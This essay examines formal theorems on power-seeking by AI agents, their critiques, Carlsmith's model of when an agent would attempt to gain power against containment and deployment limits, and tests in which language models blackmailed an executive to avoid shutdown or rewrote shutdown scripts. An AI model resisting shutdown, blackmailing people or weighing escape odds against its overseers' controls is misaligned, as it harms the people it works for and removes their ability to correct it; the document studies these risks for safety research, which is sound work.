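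Exact copies are rare outside tidy examples, and "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" describes these conditions as hard to satisfy. The paper therefore proves a further result for agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, the routes no longer have to match, and only the places where the agent can end up matter. The paper applies this result to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost catches Pac-Man at once, the game ends in one final state, whereas a surviving player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though the great majority have nothing to do with the game's actual score.

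The optimal action can also be the one that leads to less power. In one of the paper's counterexamples, one action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three end states, and the other to a state from which it can reach only two of them. With uniform random rewards, the states' powers are 3/4 and 2/3. But the action that leads to less power is optimal with probability 2/3, because going through the more powerful state is a detour unless the agent prefers the extra end state. So even in the model, optimal agents don't always go where they have the most power. The connection between power and optimality is strongest when each option rules out the other, as is usually the case when the choice is between shutting down and staying on.

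The theorems also assume that the agent knows the whole environment, that the environment is finite, and that the agent behaves perfectly. The definition of power also assumes perfect behavior, so its results can seem odd. For example, some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, so by this definition you have the power to win the lottery, even though you don't know which ticket to buy. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" offers a variant that measures what an agent can achieve with policies it knows how to find.

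### Agents that are not optimal

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replaced the assumption of perfect behaviour with retargetability. Roughly, an agent is retargetable if changing some input to its decisions, such as the utilities it gives to outcomes, can steer it from one kind of outcome to another.

In the simplest case, Pac-Man can die by ghost, eat an apple or eat a cherry. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. An agent that picks the best outcome survives in four of the six. An agent that picks the worst outcome also survives in four, because death gets the lowest number only twice. An agent that chooses at random survives two times out of three whatever the utilities are. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes above a threshold. With the threshold at 3, it is certain to survive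 in two of the six assignments and has an even chance in the other four, so the tendency is weaker but never reverses. The result fails only for an agent that does not respond in the right way to its input, such as one that always heads for the ghost.

The general theorem also gives a lower bound on the strength of the tendency, which the 2021 result did not. Suppose that whenever an input leads an agent to choose outcomes of kind A over kind B, there are *n* different ways of shuffling that input that would reverse the choice, and no two such inputs share a shuffled version. Then inputs that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least *n* to 1. For the robot, *n* is 3, which gives the same three-quarters as before. With a thousand rooms, the share would be 1,000 out of 1,001.

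Turner and Tadepalli then asked which real training methods are retargetable, using Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple. DQN, an early algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere has no effect on what it does. A better explorer such as Go-Explore can learn to leave if a sword in another room carries a higher reward than the key in the first. Writing in 2022 with game-playing agents in mind, they speculated that algorithms become more retargetable as they become more capable, and that the agents of the time were harmless in this respect because they couldn't carry out the long sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes.

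Still, the theorem also covers an agent that chooses outcomes at random and so has no goals. Such an agent "tends to seek power" only in the sense that there are more outcomes on one side of a choice than on the other. This makes the theorem impressively general, but it also suggests that its conclusion comes mostly from counting outcomes.

### Agents that have been through training

A real system does not get its goals at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They defined the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which an agent's behaviour in training would be optimal. Training rules out every other reward function but does not determine which of these the agent learns.

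One example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" were both in the set of goals consistent with the agent's training rewards. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar assumed that the agent randomly learns one goal from the set of goals consistent with its training and acts optimally on it. The agent then arrives in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It has never visited the shutdown state or any other state it can reach from this situation. Swapping the rewards of two unvisited states doesn't affect anything that happened in training, so the swapped goal is still in the set. If the agent can reach *n* states that it can keep returning to, and it cares enough about the future,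 then in each group of goals that differ only by such swaps, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) lead it to avoid shutdown. With three such states, the fraction is again three-quarters.

Shutdown is less attractive in this model than in Turner and colleagues' because the agent collects the reward for being shut down only once, whereas their robot collects it for ever. Rewards also can't be negative. If I redraw the robot's rewards uniformly from 0 to 1 under these rules, the probability that it stays on approaches certainty as γ nears 1, because even a room with a low reward eventually yields more in total than the single reward for shutting down.

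The three results differ mainly in how the agent chooses and which goals they count:

| Result | How the agent chooses | Goals it counts | Share that favours staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Optimally | All shuffled versions of any reward function | At least half |
| Turner and Tadepalli | In any retargetable way | All permitted shuffled versions of the input | At least *n*/(*n* + 1) |
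| Krakovna and Kramar | Optimally, for a goal it learned | Shuffled versions that fit its training | At least *n*/(*n* + 1) |

### Premise shifting

Thorstad first objects that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Shutdown avoidance doesn't show that any machine would try to take over. Thorstad would expect it to come later in an argument for catastrophe, as a reply to people who say we could simply switch off a machine that was trying.

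He also warned that the word "power" can mislead. In the formal sense, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales would also seek power. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they did not prove it. They also wrote that they did not yet understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. It is also not obvious that dominating others gives an agent more options. Thorstad cited the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's suggestion that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

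An older theorem does deal with resources. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examined a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent divides resources among the regions of a universe. The agent will drain a region if it doesn't care what happens there and can use the resources elsewhere. But the conclusion depends on the agent being indifferent to the region where people live, and the theorems were supposed to let us avoid the question of whether AI agents will be indifferent in this way.

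The best reply is that shutdown avoidance matters even if no agent wants to take over, because switching an agent off is the simplest remedy for a fault. I think this reply succeeds against the objection as Thorstad put it, but it shows less than it seems to. The robot avoids shutdown by walking into a corridor. Nobody has told it to shut down, and it doesn't have to disable a switch or deceive anyone. If the model included a person with a switch, and disabling the switch were the only way to the three rooms, the same counting would apply, but only because it shuffles the value the agent places on overriding that person along with all the other values.

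### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad next objects that any danger the theorems describe would be very easy to remove. He proposes replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he called Dreamland. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network, and in each it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do by staying in the world, and most reward functions then favour going there.

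Suppose that the robot, after saving its files, can choose between being off and six new end states, in each of which it sits in a cupboard forever and counts a different breed of sheep. There are now seven end states on the shutdown side and three on the other. With γ near 1, the probability that staying on is optimal drops from 3/4 to 3/10. The robot also now has more power after saving its files (7/8) than in the corridor, where its power is still 3/4. Yet nobody would feel safer because these six end states had been added.

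Thorstad presented this as a dilemma for the theorems' defenders. If they accept the result, developers can remove the danger by building a Dreamland. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep are much the same, they have given up the counting argument, because we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states on each side.

The defenders should accept the second option and count features of states instead. A real goal usually depends on such features, like whether the report is finished or how much money is in the account, and doesn't give every state an independent reward. Suppose the robot cares nothing for breeds of sheep, so that being off and all six kinds of counting share a single random reward. Shutdown then has one draw against three, and the probability that staying on is optimal goes back to 3/4. Turner and Tadepalli used rewards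 of this kind in part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward depends on which items the player is carrying, so extra rooms with no new items would add nothing to the count. Their result for this case is weaker, since it establishes only "at least half" and not a strict majority.

This answers the Dreamland problem, but the result now depends on which differences the agent cares about, and a diagram of the environment doesn't show that. If the robot were also indifferent between the kitchen, the library and the workshop, each side would have one draw and the probability would be 1/2. We can reasonably expect useful agents to care about differences in the outside world, because people will pay them to change it. But this is a claim about the goals that developers are likely to give their systems, which brings us back to the robot that stays on so that it can fetch the coffee.

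### Shuffled goals and real ones

I find the objection to the shuffling itself the most damaging. An agent acts on the goals it has, so we cannot learn what it will do from how it would act if someone shuffled them. Thorstad called this motivational inertness. He supposed that the theorems must be meant to show something further, namely that an agent willing to shut down is lucky to be so, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the shuffled goals.

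He tested this on his own values. He could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these acts at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to shuffle those numbers among the acts, 18 make a crime the best choice, the same proportion as the shuffled goals that keep the robot switched on. But the process that gave him his values was never likely to produce most of the alternatives, however many there are, so it would be absurd to conclude that he had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the proportion without making him any more dangerous.

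Thorstad (2024) made a related complaint that the theorems ignore the people who design AI systems. We want to know what will happen when designers choose reward functions with some care, and a theorem about arbitrary reward functions shows at most that they should do so. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They granted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but argued that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad forms of power-seeking. They may well be right, but their theorem gives no evidence of how hard it is.

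Krakovna and Kramar provide the best formal reply. Even careful designers can influence only what happens in training. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, training doesn't select between them, and the agent could end up with either. The upbringing that gave Thorstad his values presumably dealt with robbery, but an AI agent may face a kind of choice unlike anything in its training.

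This would be a strong reply if agents picked at random among the compatible goals, but that is an assumption, which the theorem doesn't prove. Learning usually carries over from one situation to another. Someone who has learned not to rob old ladies in Nashville is not equally likely to rob or help them in Memphis, although both policies fit their behavior in Nashville. Even the agent in CoinRun did not acquire a random goal. It learned to run to the end of the level, which is wrong but easy to understand, and it kept doing this in levels it had never seen. The experiment shows that training can fail to determine an agent's goal, but it gives no evidence that the goals compatible with training are equally likely.

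The theorem also requires that the agent was never in a shutdown state during training. If developers include shutdown in training, the theorem no longer applies, though the agent might still learn to shut down only in familiar circumstances.

A different reply is that training pushes agents towards power, which doesn't require assuming that goals are random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes an argument of this kind. Suppose a capable system with a misaligned goal behaves well in training because it expects its supervisors to penalise anything else. Rewarding this behaviour then strengthens the misaligned goal. After training, the system may notice that its circumstances have changed and seek power more directly. If this is right, power-seeking goals would be more likely than a random draw suggests, and Thorstad's point about upbringing would count against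 him. But the argument assumes that the system already has a misaligned goal and understands its supervisors well. A theorem about permutations establishes neither, so the argument needs evidence from real systems.

### Turner's later doubts

Turner now doubts the framework of the 2021 paper. On his website, TurnTrout, he calls the study of optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame". He prefers his paper with Tadepalli, which he thinks at least has a chance of applying to realistic agents and training. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he had already called maximising an objective an unnatural way to think about the properties we want from a transformative AI system, a view he said drew on the power-seeking results.

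He mainly doubts whether an agent's reward function describes its goals. In a footnote to their paper, Turner and Tadepalli explained that reward in training modifies a neural network, and that the network does not necessarily come to want reward or pursue it in new situations. A later version of the 2021 paper, which appears in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, contains a similar warning that treating the reward function as the agent's goal is roughly right in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, and wrong in others. If it is wrong for a given system, a theorem about most reward functions does not by itself apply to most of the goals that system might have.

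None of this is a retraction of the mathematics. Turner and colleagues had already written in the original paper that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

### What a policy-maker can infer

A policy-maker should not treat any of the fractions as a forecast. A regulator who concluded from the robot example that the next AI model had a 75 per cent chance of resisting shutdown would be making the same mistake as someone who gave Thorstad a 75 per cent chance of being a criminal. The theorems also give no reason to expect that AI will disempower humanity, since the models contain no humans, and they don't establish how capable a system must be to be dangerous. Thorstad argued that the political attention given to existential risk from AI calls for a correspondingly strong argument, but the theorems alone do not provide one.

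The theorems do support the lesson of the coffee robot, that an agent may have reason to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. It isn't safe to rely on an agent being an imperfect optimiser either, because Turner and Tadepalli's results cover many ways of making decisions that aren't perfectly optimal. A regulator could reasonably ask a developer for evidence that its agent accepts shutdown, including mid-task and in situations unlike its training.

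That is a reason to test and to keep a means of control that does not depend on the agent's cooperation. To justify strict limits on a particular system, one would need to know what the theorems leave out, such as how much more the agent could achieve with extra power, what it would have to give up to get that power, and whether it would be likely to succeed. Tarsney pointed out that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the general tendency cannot be used to predict what the agent will do.

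## When would a capable agent have reason to seek power?

Power can be useful to an agent that still has good reason not to seek it, as money is in Thorstad's bank example. To predict whether an agent will seek power, we need to know what it would risk or give up by trying, how likely it is to succeed, and what it could do instead.

An agent's chance of successfully acquiring resources and technology depends on its ability, whatever it wants. The costs of acquiring them depend on its desires, as Gallow (2024) seems right to argue in *Instrumental Divergence*. On his account, a cost is something the agent doesn't want. We would therefore be assuming something about a superintelligent agent's desires if we said these costs were much lower for it than for us, and so expected it to be more willing to accept them. The orthogonality thesis should make us wary of such assumptions.

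### An agent with random desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and supposes we know nothing about what it wants. He represents its desires by giving each way the world might turn out a number, which is higher the more Sia likes that world. He then draws the numbers at random under three assumptions. First, we don't expect Sia to like any one world more than another. Second, each number is as likely to fall a given distance above the average as the same distance below it. Third, knowing how much Sia likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes any other.

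His first result is that, given any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. For any set of desires, reflecting the strength of each desire about the average turns every like into an equally strong dislike. The reflected desires are just as probable as the originals, and they reverse Sia's preference between the two options. Sia is therefore as likely to prefer acquiring more computers as doing without them.

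Random desires do favour some options when there are three or more, and Gallow derives three biases.

Sia tends to choose options that leave less to chance. An option with one certain outcome is as good or bad as that outcome. An option with many possible outcomes averages Sia's likes and dislikes, so it tends to be middling, and a middling option is rarely the best of several. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an option's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared outcome probabilities. This is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely outcomes. The effect can be small. In one illustration, Sia has three options and chooses them with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

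Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Sia might also care about the change itself, so it has three worlds to compare: keeping its desires and choosing *a*, keeping them and choosing *b*, and changing them and choosing *a*. If the values it gives these worlds come from the same distribution, one of the two in which it keeps its desires will be best two times out of three. Keeping one's desires is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow supports, and Southan et al. dispute it in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*.

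Sia is biased towards options that leave it more choices later. In a game with five prizes, it can each day take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. The first prize is its favourite only one time in five, so it has an 80 per cent chance of waiting on the first day. Sia has this bias whether it makes a plan and sticks to it or reconsiders at every step.

This last bias resembles the result that kept Turner's robot switched on, but Gallow shows that this bias differs from a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so it will probably play.

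Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, cognitive improvement, technological development or resource acquisition. If anything, Sia has some reason to avoid improving its own mind, because it can't predict what it will choose once it is cleverer, so the improvement leaves more to chance. The bias towards leaving less to chance can also conflict with the bias towards having more choices. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow admitted that an action that opens up more choices is usually less predictable, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular case.

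A bias toward an option may not make that option likely. If someone asks you to pick a number between one and a billion, you are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but you probably won't say either. Gallow proves that in a single decision among three options, Sia has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing each, so no option can have more than a 50 per cent chance. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, though it contains some grains of truth, and that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fears.

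Gallow's assumption that Sia's desires are independent makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π likes every world in which many digits get calculated, and extra computers help it reach many of those worlds. If how much it likes each world is instead a separate random draw, its desires lack this pattern, which is the main reason to expect a general-purpose resource to be useful. Gallow agreed that the place to object was his probability distribution over desires, and he asked his critics which distribution they would use instead.

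### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney also assumes that we are ignorant of the agent's goals, but he doesn't need its desires to be independent. He defines a lottery as a list of final outcomes with a probability for each, and an agent's power in a given situation as the set of lotteries its available strategies can produce. An agent therefore has more power when it can produce a wider range of lotteries.

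His random agent maximises expected utility, and its utilities come from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Any shuffling of the utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, no assignment of utilities is ruled out in advance, and the agent is almost certain to care about something, so it doesn't value all outcomes alike. When two options are equally good, it picks at random. Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence for a choice between two options, one of which gives the agent more power:

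- Power is *weakly* convergent if the random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option.
- It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it.
- It is *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

Each must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

In his Proposition 1, one option gives an agent more power than another if it makes available every lottery the other does and at least one more. Power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. Suppose an agent can order tea or coffee for a meeting, and with a larger budget could also order juice. If it never likes two drinks equally, juice is its favourite one time in three, and then it wants the larger budget. Otherwise it has no preference between the budgets and tosses a coin. It therefore chooses the larger budget two times in three.

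The proof works the same way. The agent loses nothing by choosing the larger set, because it still contains the best lottery in the smaller set. If the larger set also contains a lottery that the smaller one lacks, some utilities rank that lottery above everything in the smaller set. This is because the smaller set is a solid shape without dents, and a flat surface can always separate such a shape from a point outside it. The direction the surface faces gives the utilities. Slightly different utilities produce the same ranking, so there is a positive probability that the random agent has such utilities and strictly prefers the larger set.

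Proposition 2 requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose there are three outcomes. In a weak position, the agent can give any one of them a probability of 50 per cent, leaving 25 per cent for each of the others. In a strong position, it can give any one 80 per cent, leaving 10 per cent for each of the others. Every agent with a preference among the outcomes does better in the strong position, so power in this sense is absolutely convergent. Tarsney proves the general result by taking the agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set. Because the larger set extends past that lottery on all sides, the agent can improve on it by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one while staying within the larger set.

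An agent in this situation will also take risks to gain power. If it gives its favourite outcome a value of 1 and the other two a value of 0, the strong position is worth 0.8 and the weak one 0.5. To move from the weak position to the strong one, it would accept up to a 37.5 per cent risk of ending up with nothing.

Tarsney thinks these two results partly vindicate other items on the usual list. If an agent dies, it can get only one lottery, and it could presumably have got roughly the same one by staying alive and doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney is less confident about money and computing capacity, which don't help with every possible end. Gallow reaches a different conclusion about survival, partly because Sia can care about how an outcome comes about. Sia might value being dead differently from being alive and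 idle, or dislike breaking off its calculations to acquire computers. Real agents may well have preferences like these. Tarsney grants that a strong enough aversion to seeking power would defeat absolute convergence. But he suspects the weaker forms would still hold, because an agent we know nothing about is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it.

### When power has no ranking

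Nearly every real choice closes off something that another choice would have left open, so Propositions 1 and 2 rarely apply exactly. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no score for power can solve this by ranking every pair of situations, at least if a random agent must never be likelier to choose the lower-scoring one.

He proves it with two kinds of power that suit different agents. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can eliminate any one of them, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, while the other nine have 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please values one outcome at 0 and all the others at 1. It prefers the first situation, which is worth 1 to it, over the second, which is worth 11/12. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and all the others at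 0. It prefers the second situation, which is worth 1/4 to it, over the first, which is worth only 1/9. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, we can't say which kind it is or which situation it will probably choose.

The problem mostly disappears when one of the options is absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better than that, whether it is easy or hard to please. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It may be little use for predicting what an agent would do in a world like ours, where pursuing power is risky and even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power.

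An agent can gain power in this sense without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who are all so meek that they would go along with any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, which is the situation people fear with AI.

He would be most interested in how likely an agent is to seek power when it has only a limited chance of success and the penalty for failure is high, but he does not calculate this. Doing so would require knowing something about the agent's goals and circumstances.

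### Carlsmith's account of incentives

In a 2025 essay, part of a series on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith examined when a capable agent would have reason to seek power. He thought discussions of instrumental convergence, including some of his own earlier work, often left the idea too vague.

An agent's incentives to seek power matter only if it can plan and has strategic awareness, which Carlsmith's 2021 report already assumed. It must also stick to its plans and care about results far enough ahead to gain the power and use it. An agent that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may not have time to break into other computers, even if the extra capacity would help a lot. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are short enough to give an agent little reason to seek power on a large scale, but helping a company grow over five years might give it more.

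He then compares the agent's best plan for gaining power in ways nobody intended with its best option for behaving acceptably. The comparison depends on the agent's chance of success, how much it values the power it would gain, how much it dislikes what it must do along the way (its inhibitions), how bad failure would be for it, and how satisfied it would be if it complied.

Carlsmith describes an employee considering hacking into her company's payment system. She would get about $10 million but would have to leave the country and live under another name. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her decision also depends on whether she likes her job, how much she minds lying and stealing, and what would happen if she failed. Getting caught could be far worse for her than being unable to get into the system, which might do her very little harm.

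### A threshold for attempts

If an agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities, we can turn this comparison into a formula. Let *p* be the agent's estimate of its chance of success, S the value it places on succeeding, F the value of failing and B the value of its best compliant option. S and F already take account of anything it dislikes doing along the way. The attempt is worth *p*S + (1 − *p*)F, so if S is greater than F, it pays when

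*p* > (B − F)/(S − F).

Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0. An agent that gets most of what it wants by complying (B = 0.9) has reason to seek power only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. The threshold is 30 per cent for an agent with B = 0.3, and 2 per cent for one that gets almost nothing it wants by complying (B = 0.02). All three agents would benefit from power, but with a 50 per cent chance of success, only the first would comply.

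These figures assume that the agent loses everything if it fails. Suppose instead that nobody notices a failed attempt, so the agent ends up only 0.01 worse off than if it had complied:

| Value of complying (B) | Chance needed if failure is worth 0 | Chance needed if failure costs only 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 9% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 1.4% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 1% |

The more content an agent is with its situation, the more it has to lose from a failed attempt to gain power. This discourages it from trying only if failure would actually lead to that loss, so catching failed attempts matters even when they do no harm. Developers could also make failure worse for the agent, but Carlsmith urges great care about this, for ethical as well as practical reasons.

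An inhibition also raises the threshold. If the attempt requires lying, and the agent minds lying by *c* whether or not it succeeds, the chance of success it needs rises by *c*/(S − F). With failure again worth 0 and an inhibition of 0.4, the agent with B at 0.3 needs a 70 per cent chance of success. With an inhibition of 0.8, it would do better not to try even if success were certain.

When *p* is close to 1, the agent can practically ignore failure and only has to prefer success to complying. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting AI takeover relies on this situation. Its defenders usually imagine a superintelligent system that can take over very easily and in many different ways. If such a system had an inhibition about lying, it could look for a route that didn't involve anything it counted as lying. Even a slight preference for having taken over would then be enough. If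 success is less certain or there are fewer routes, we have to look at the agent's motives in much more detail.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, though not obvious, that the first superintelligent agent would have this advantage if AI abilities rose very quickly. Many slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and some might be guarding the agent, but they could also cooperate with it and raise its chance of success. He expects that it will be harder to avoid depending on the good behaviour of many AI systems together than on the good behaviour of a single one.

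Nobody can measure B for a real system, and an agent may not weigh its options this way, as Carlsmith acknowledges of his own framework. The formula is more useful for working out whether a change in circumstances gives an agent more or less reason to seek power than for predicting what a particular agent will do.

### What each measure changes

Containment lowers *p*. An agent with B at 0.3 and an even chance of copying itself to computers outside its developer's control would try to do so. If the developer closes off the network and the chance falls to 10 per cent, that agent no longer has reason to try. An agent with B at 0.02 would still try, but it would fail nine times out of ten. The barrier blocks both agents equally well but deters only the first. Deterrence also depends on the agent knowing how strong the barrier is, because an agent that overestimates its chances may try even when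 it is likely to fail.

Capability gating holds back systems for which *p* would otherwise be high. Consider three successive models with the same goals and B at 0.3, whose chances of success are 2, 20 and 50 per cent. The first two comply and the third does not, and the good behaviour of the earlier models gave no warning of this. This is the most direct link between the power-seeking argument and limits on capability, because a developer that tests a model's abilities can hold it back until safeguards lower its chance of success again. The gate must also account for the model's surroundings, because the same skill is much more likely to succeed against weak defences than against strong ones.

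Staged deployment limits how many attempts are possible and how much is at stake. Suppose a company installs an agent with B at 0.02 in fifty offices, with an independent 3 per cent chance of success in each. An attempt is worthwhile for the agent in every office, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 78 per cent. If the company starts with five offices, that chance is about 14 per cent, and the company can learn from any failures it detects before installing the rest. Narrow permissions also reduce S. If success is worth only 0.35 to an agent that gets 0.3 by complying, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 86 per cent, assuming again that failure is worth 0.

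An agent that expects wider permissions later can have a strong reason to comply for now. If an attempt to gain power has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding today, and the agent expects a 90 per cent chance after the next review, it does better to behave well until then.

### How restrictions can backfire

All three measures can also lower B, which makes an attempt worthwhile at a smaller chance of success. Suppose an agent has B at 0.3 and a 20 per cent chance of success, so it complies. Its developer then tightens containment, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent, and announces that a model with different goals will soon replace the agent. If the agent cares about what happens after its replacement, B might fall to 0.02. In that case an attempt is now worthwhile, even though it is half as likely to succeed.

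The same thing can happen with people. If the company in Carlsmith's earlier example told its contractor Bob that it would dismiss him on Friday whatever he did, it would have to guard its bank account more carefully.

How serious this is depends on what the agent wants. An agent that cares only about finishing today's report loses nothing if its developer replaces it next month, and it may not mind working offline if the report doesn't require the internet. Restrictions are least likely to backfire when they block unauthorised routes but still let the agent pursue its legitimate goals. A developer who doesn't know the agent's goals can only guess which restrictions do this.

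Carlsmith therefore recommends working on an agent's options and its motives together. He compares this to preventing crime, which people do both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, a later essay in the series, considers improving the agent's best compliant option, which would raise B. It also suggests that limiting an agent's options is most promising for earlier, weaker systems.

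## What have tests of language models found?

Nobody can read a language model's goals directly, so researchers give it tasks in which an unauthorised step, such as blocking its own shutdown, would help, and count how often it takes that step.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, distinguished a system's capability, or what it can do, from its propensity, or what it tends to try. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, covers both. Models' success rate on tests of self-replication rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, but the institute had no evidence yet of models attempting it spontaneously. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported another capability test, in which the institute told OpenAI models to break into a simulated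 company network. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. These skills would improve an agent's chances if it tried to gain power. But the institute had ordered the attack and disabled the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show whether they would try it unasked.

### The blackmail scenario

The best-known test of propensity is *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its researchers had models play an AI assistant at an invented company and gave them a goal and access to the company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and that the company planned to shut the assistant down.

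*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal an affair unless someone stopped their shutdown. Most of the models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar when the researchers deliberately removed less harmful options. Anthropic also found that the threat of replacement sometimes led to this behaviour even without any conflict over the model's goal, and that explicit warnings against causing harm did not reliably stop it.

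Summerfield and colleagues objected to what people inferred from the model's behavior in Anthropic's scenario. They compared the model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly, which doesn't tell us what the actor believes or how he behaves off stage. Anthropic acknowledged in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model.

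This is a good reason not to use the blackmail rates to predict how often models would blackmail people in ordinary offices. It is less reassuring about the models, because they resorted to blackmail without being asked and their training did not prevent it. If an agent with access to a company's real email blackmailed an executive, the harm to the executive would be much the same whether or not the agent was playing a part.

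### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a simpler experiment in 2025. Partway through a series of maths problems, a model was told that requesting the next problem would trigger a script that shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply, and in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow the shutdown. The Claude and Gemini models followed the procedure almost every time under the same conditions. Palisade later strengthened the instructions to say that accepting shutdown came before everything else. Resistance fell in most models, but *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90 per cent of the time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*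 sets aside the most resistant models and argues that most of the findings for the remaining twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined why models resisted. The researchers rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's written reasoning. When it did not comply, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish its task, or at least save its progress. The researchers then varied what they told it, running each version 1,000 times:

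| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same priority, and shutdown means a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

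Google DeepMind counted a run as non-compliant if Gemini did anything except immediately request the next problem, including looking through the files or trying to submit answers early. The first figure therefore does not mean that Gemini committed sabotage in the other 93 per cent of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so we can't compare the two sets of rates directly.

The same clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and the smaller o4-mini over 500 runs. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent after 1,000 runs, or about 0.6 per cent after 500. The wording of the instructions also mattered a great deal. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's, even when the DeepMind researchers tried them in their version of the test.

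### Wanting to survive and wanting to finish

Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did. The user had given the model a task and also told it to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing, without saying which mattered more. The researchers took this as evidence of a risk of accidents, in which neither user nor model intends harm, and not of a model pursuing its own agenda.

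The experiment counts against the idea that these models valued survival for its own sake, but Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments don't depend on that idea. Russell's coffee robot would have no reason to resist shutdown once it had delivered the coffee. Similarly, Gemini complied perfectly after finishing its task, which is what we would expect if it had resisted for instrumental reasons.

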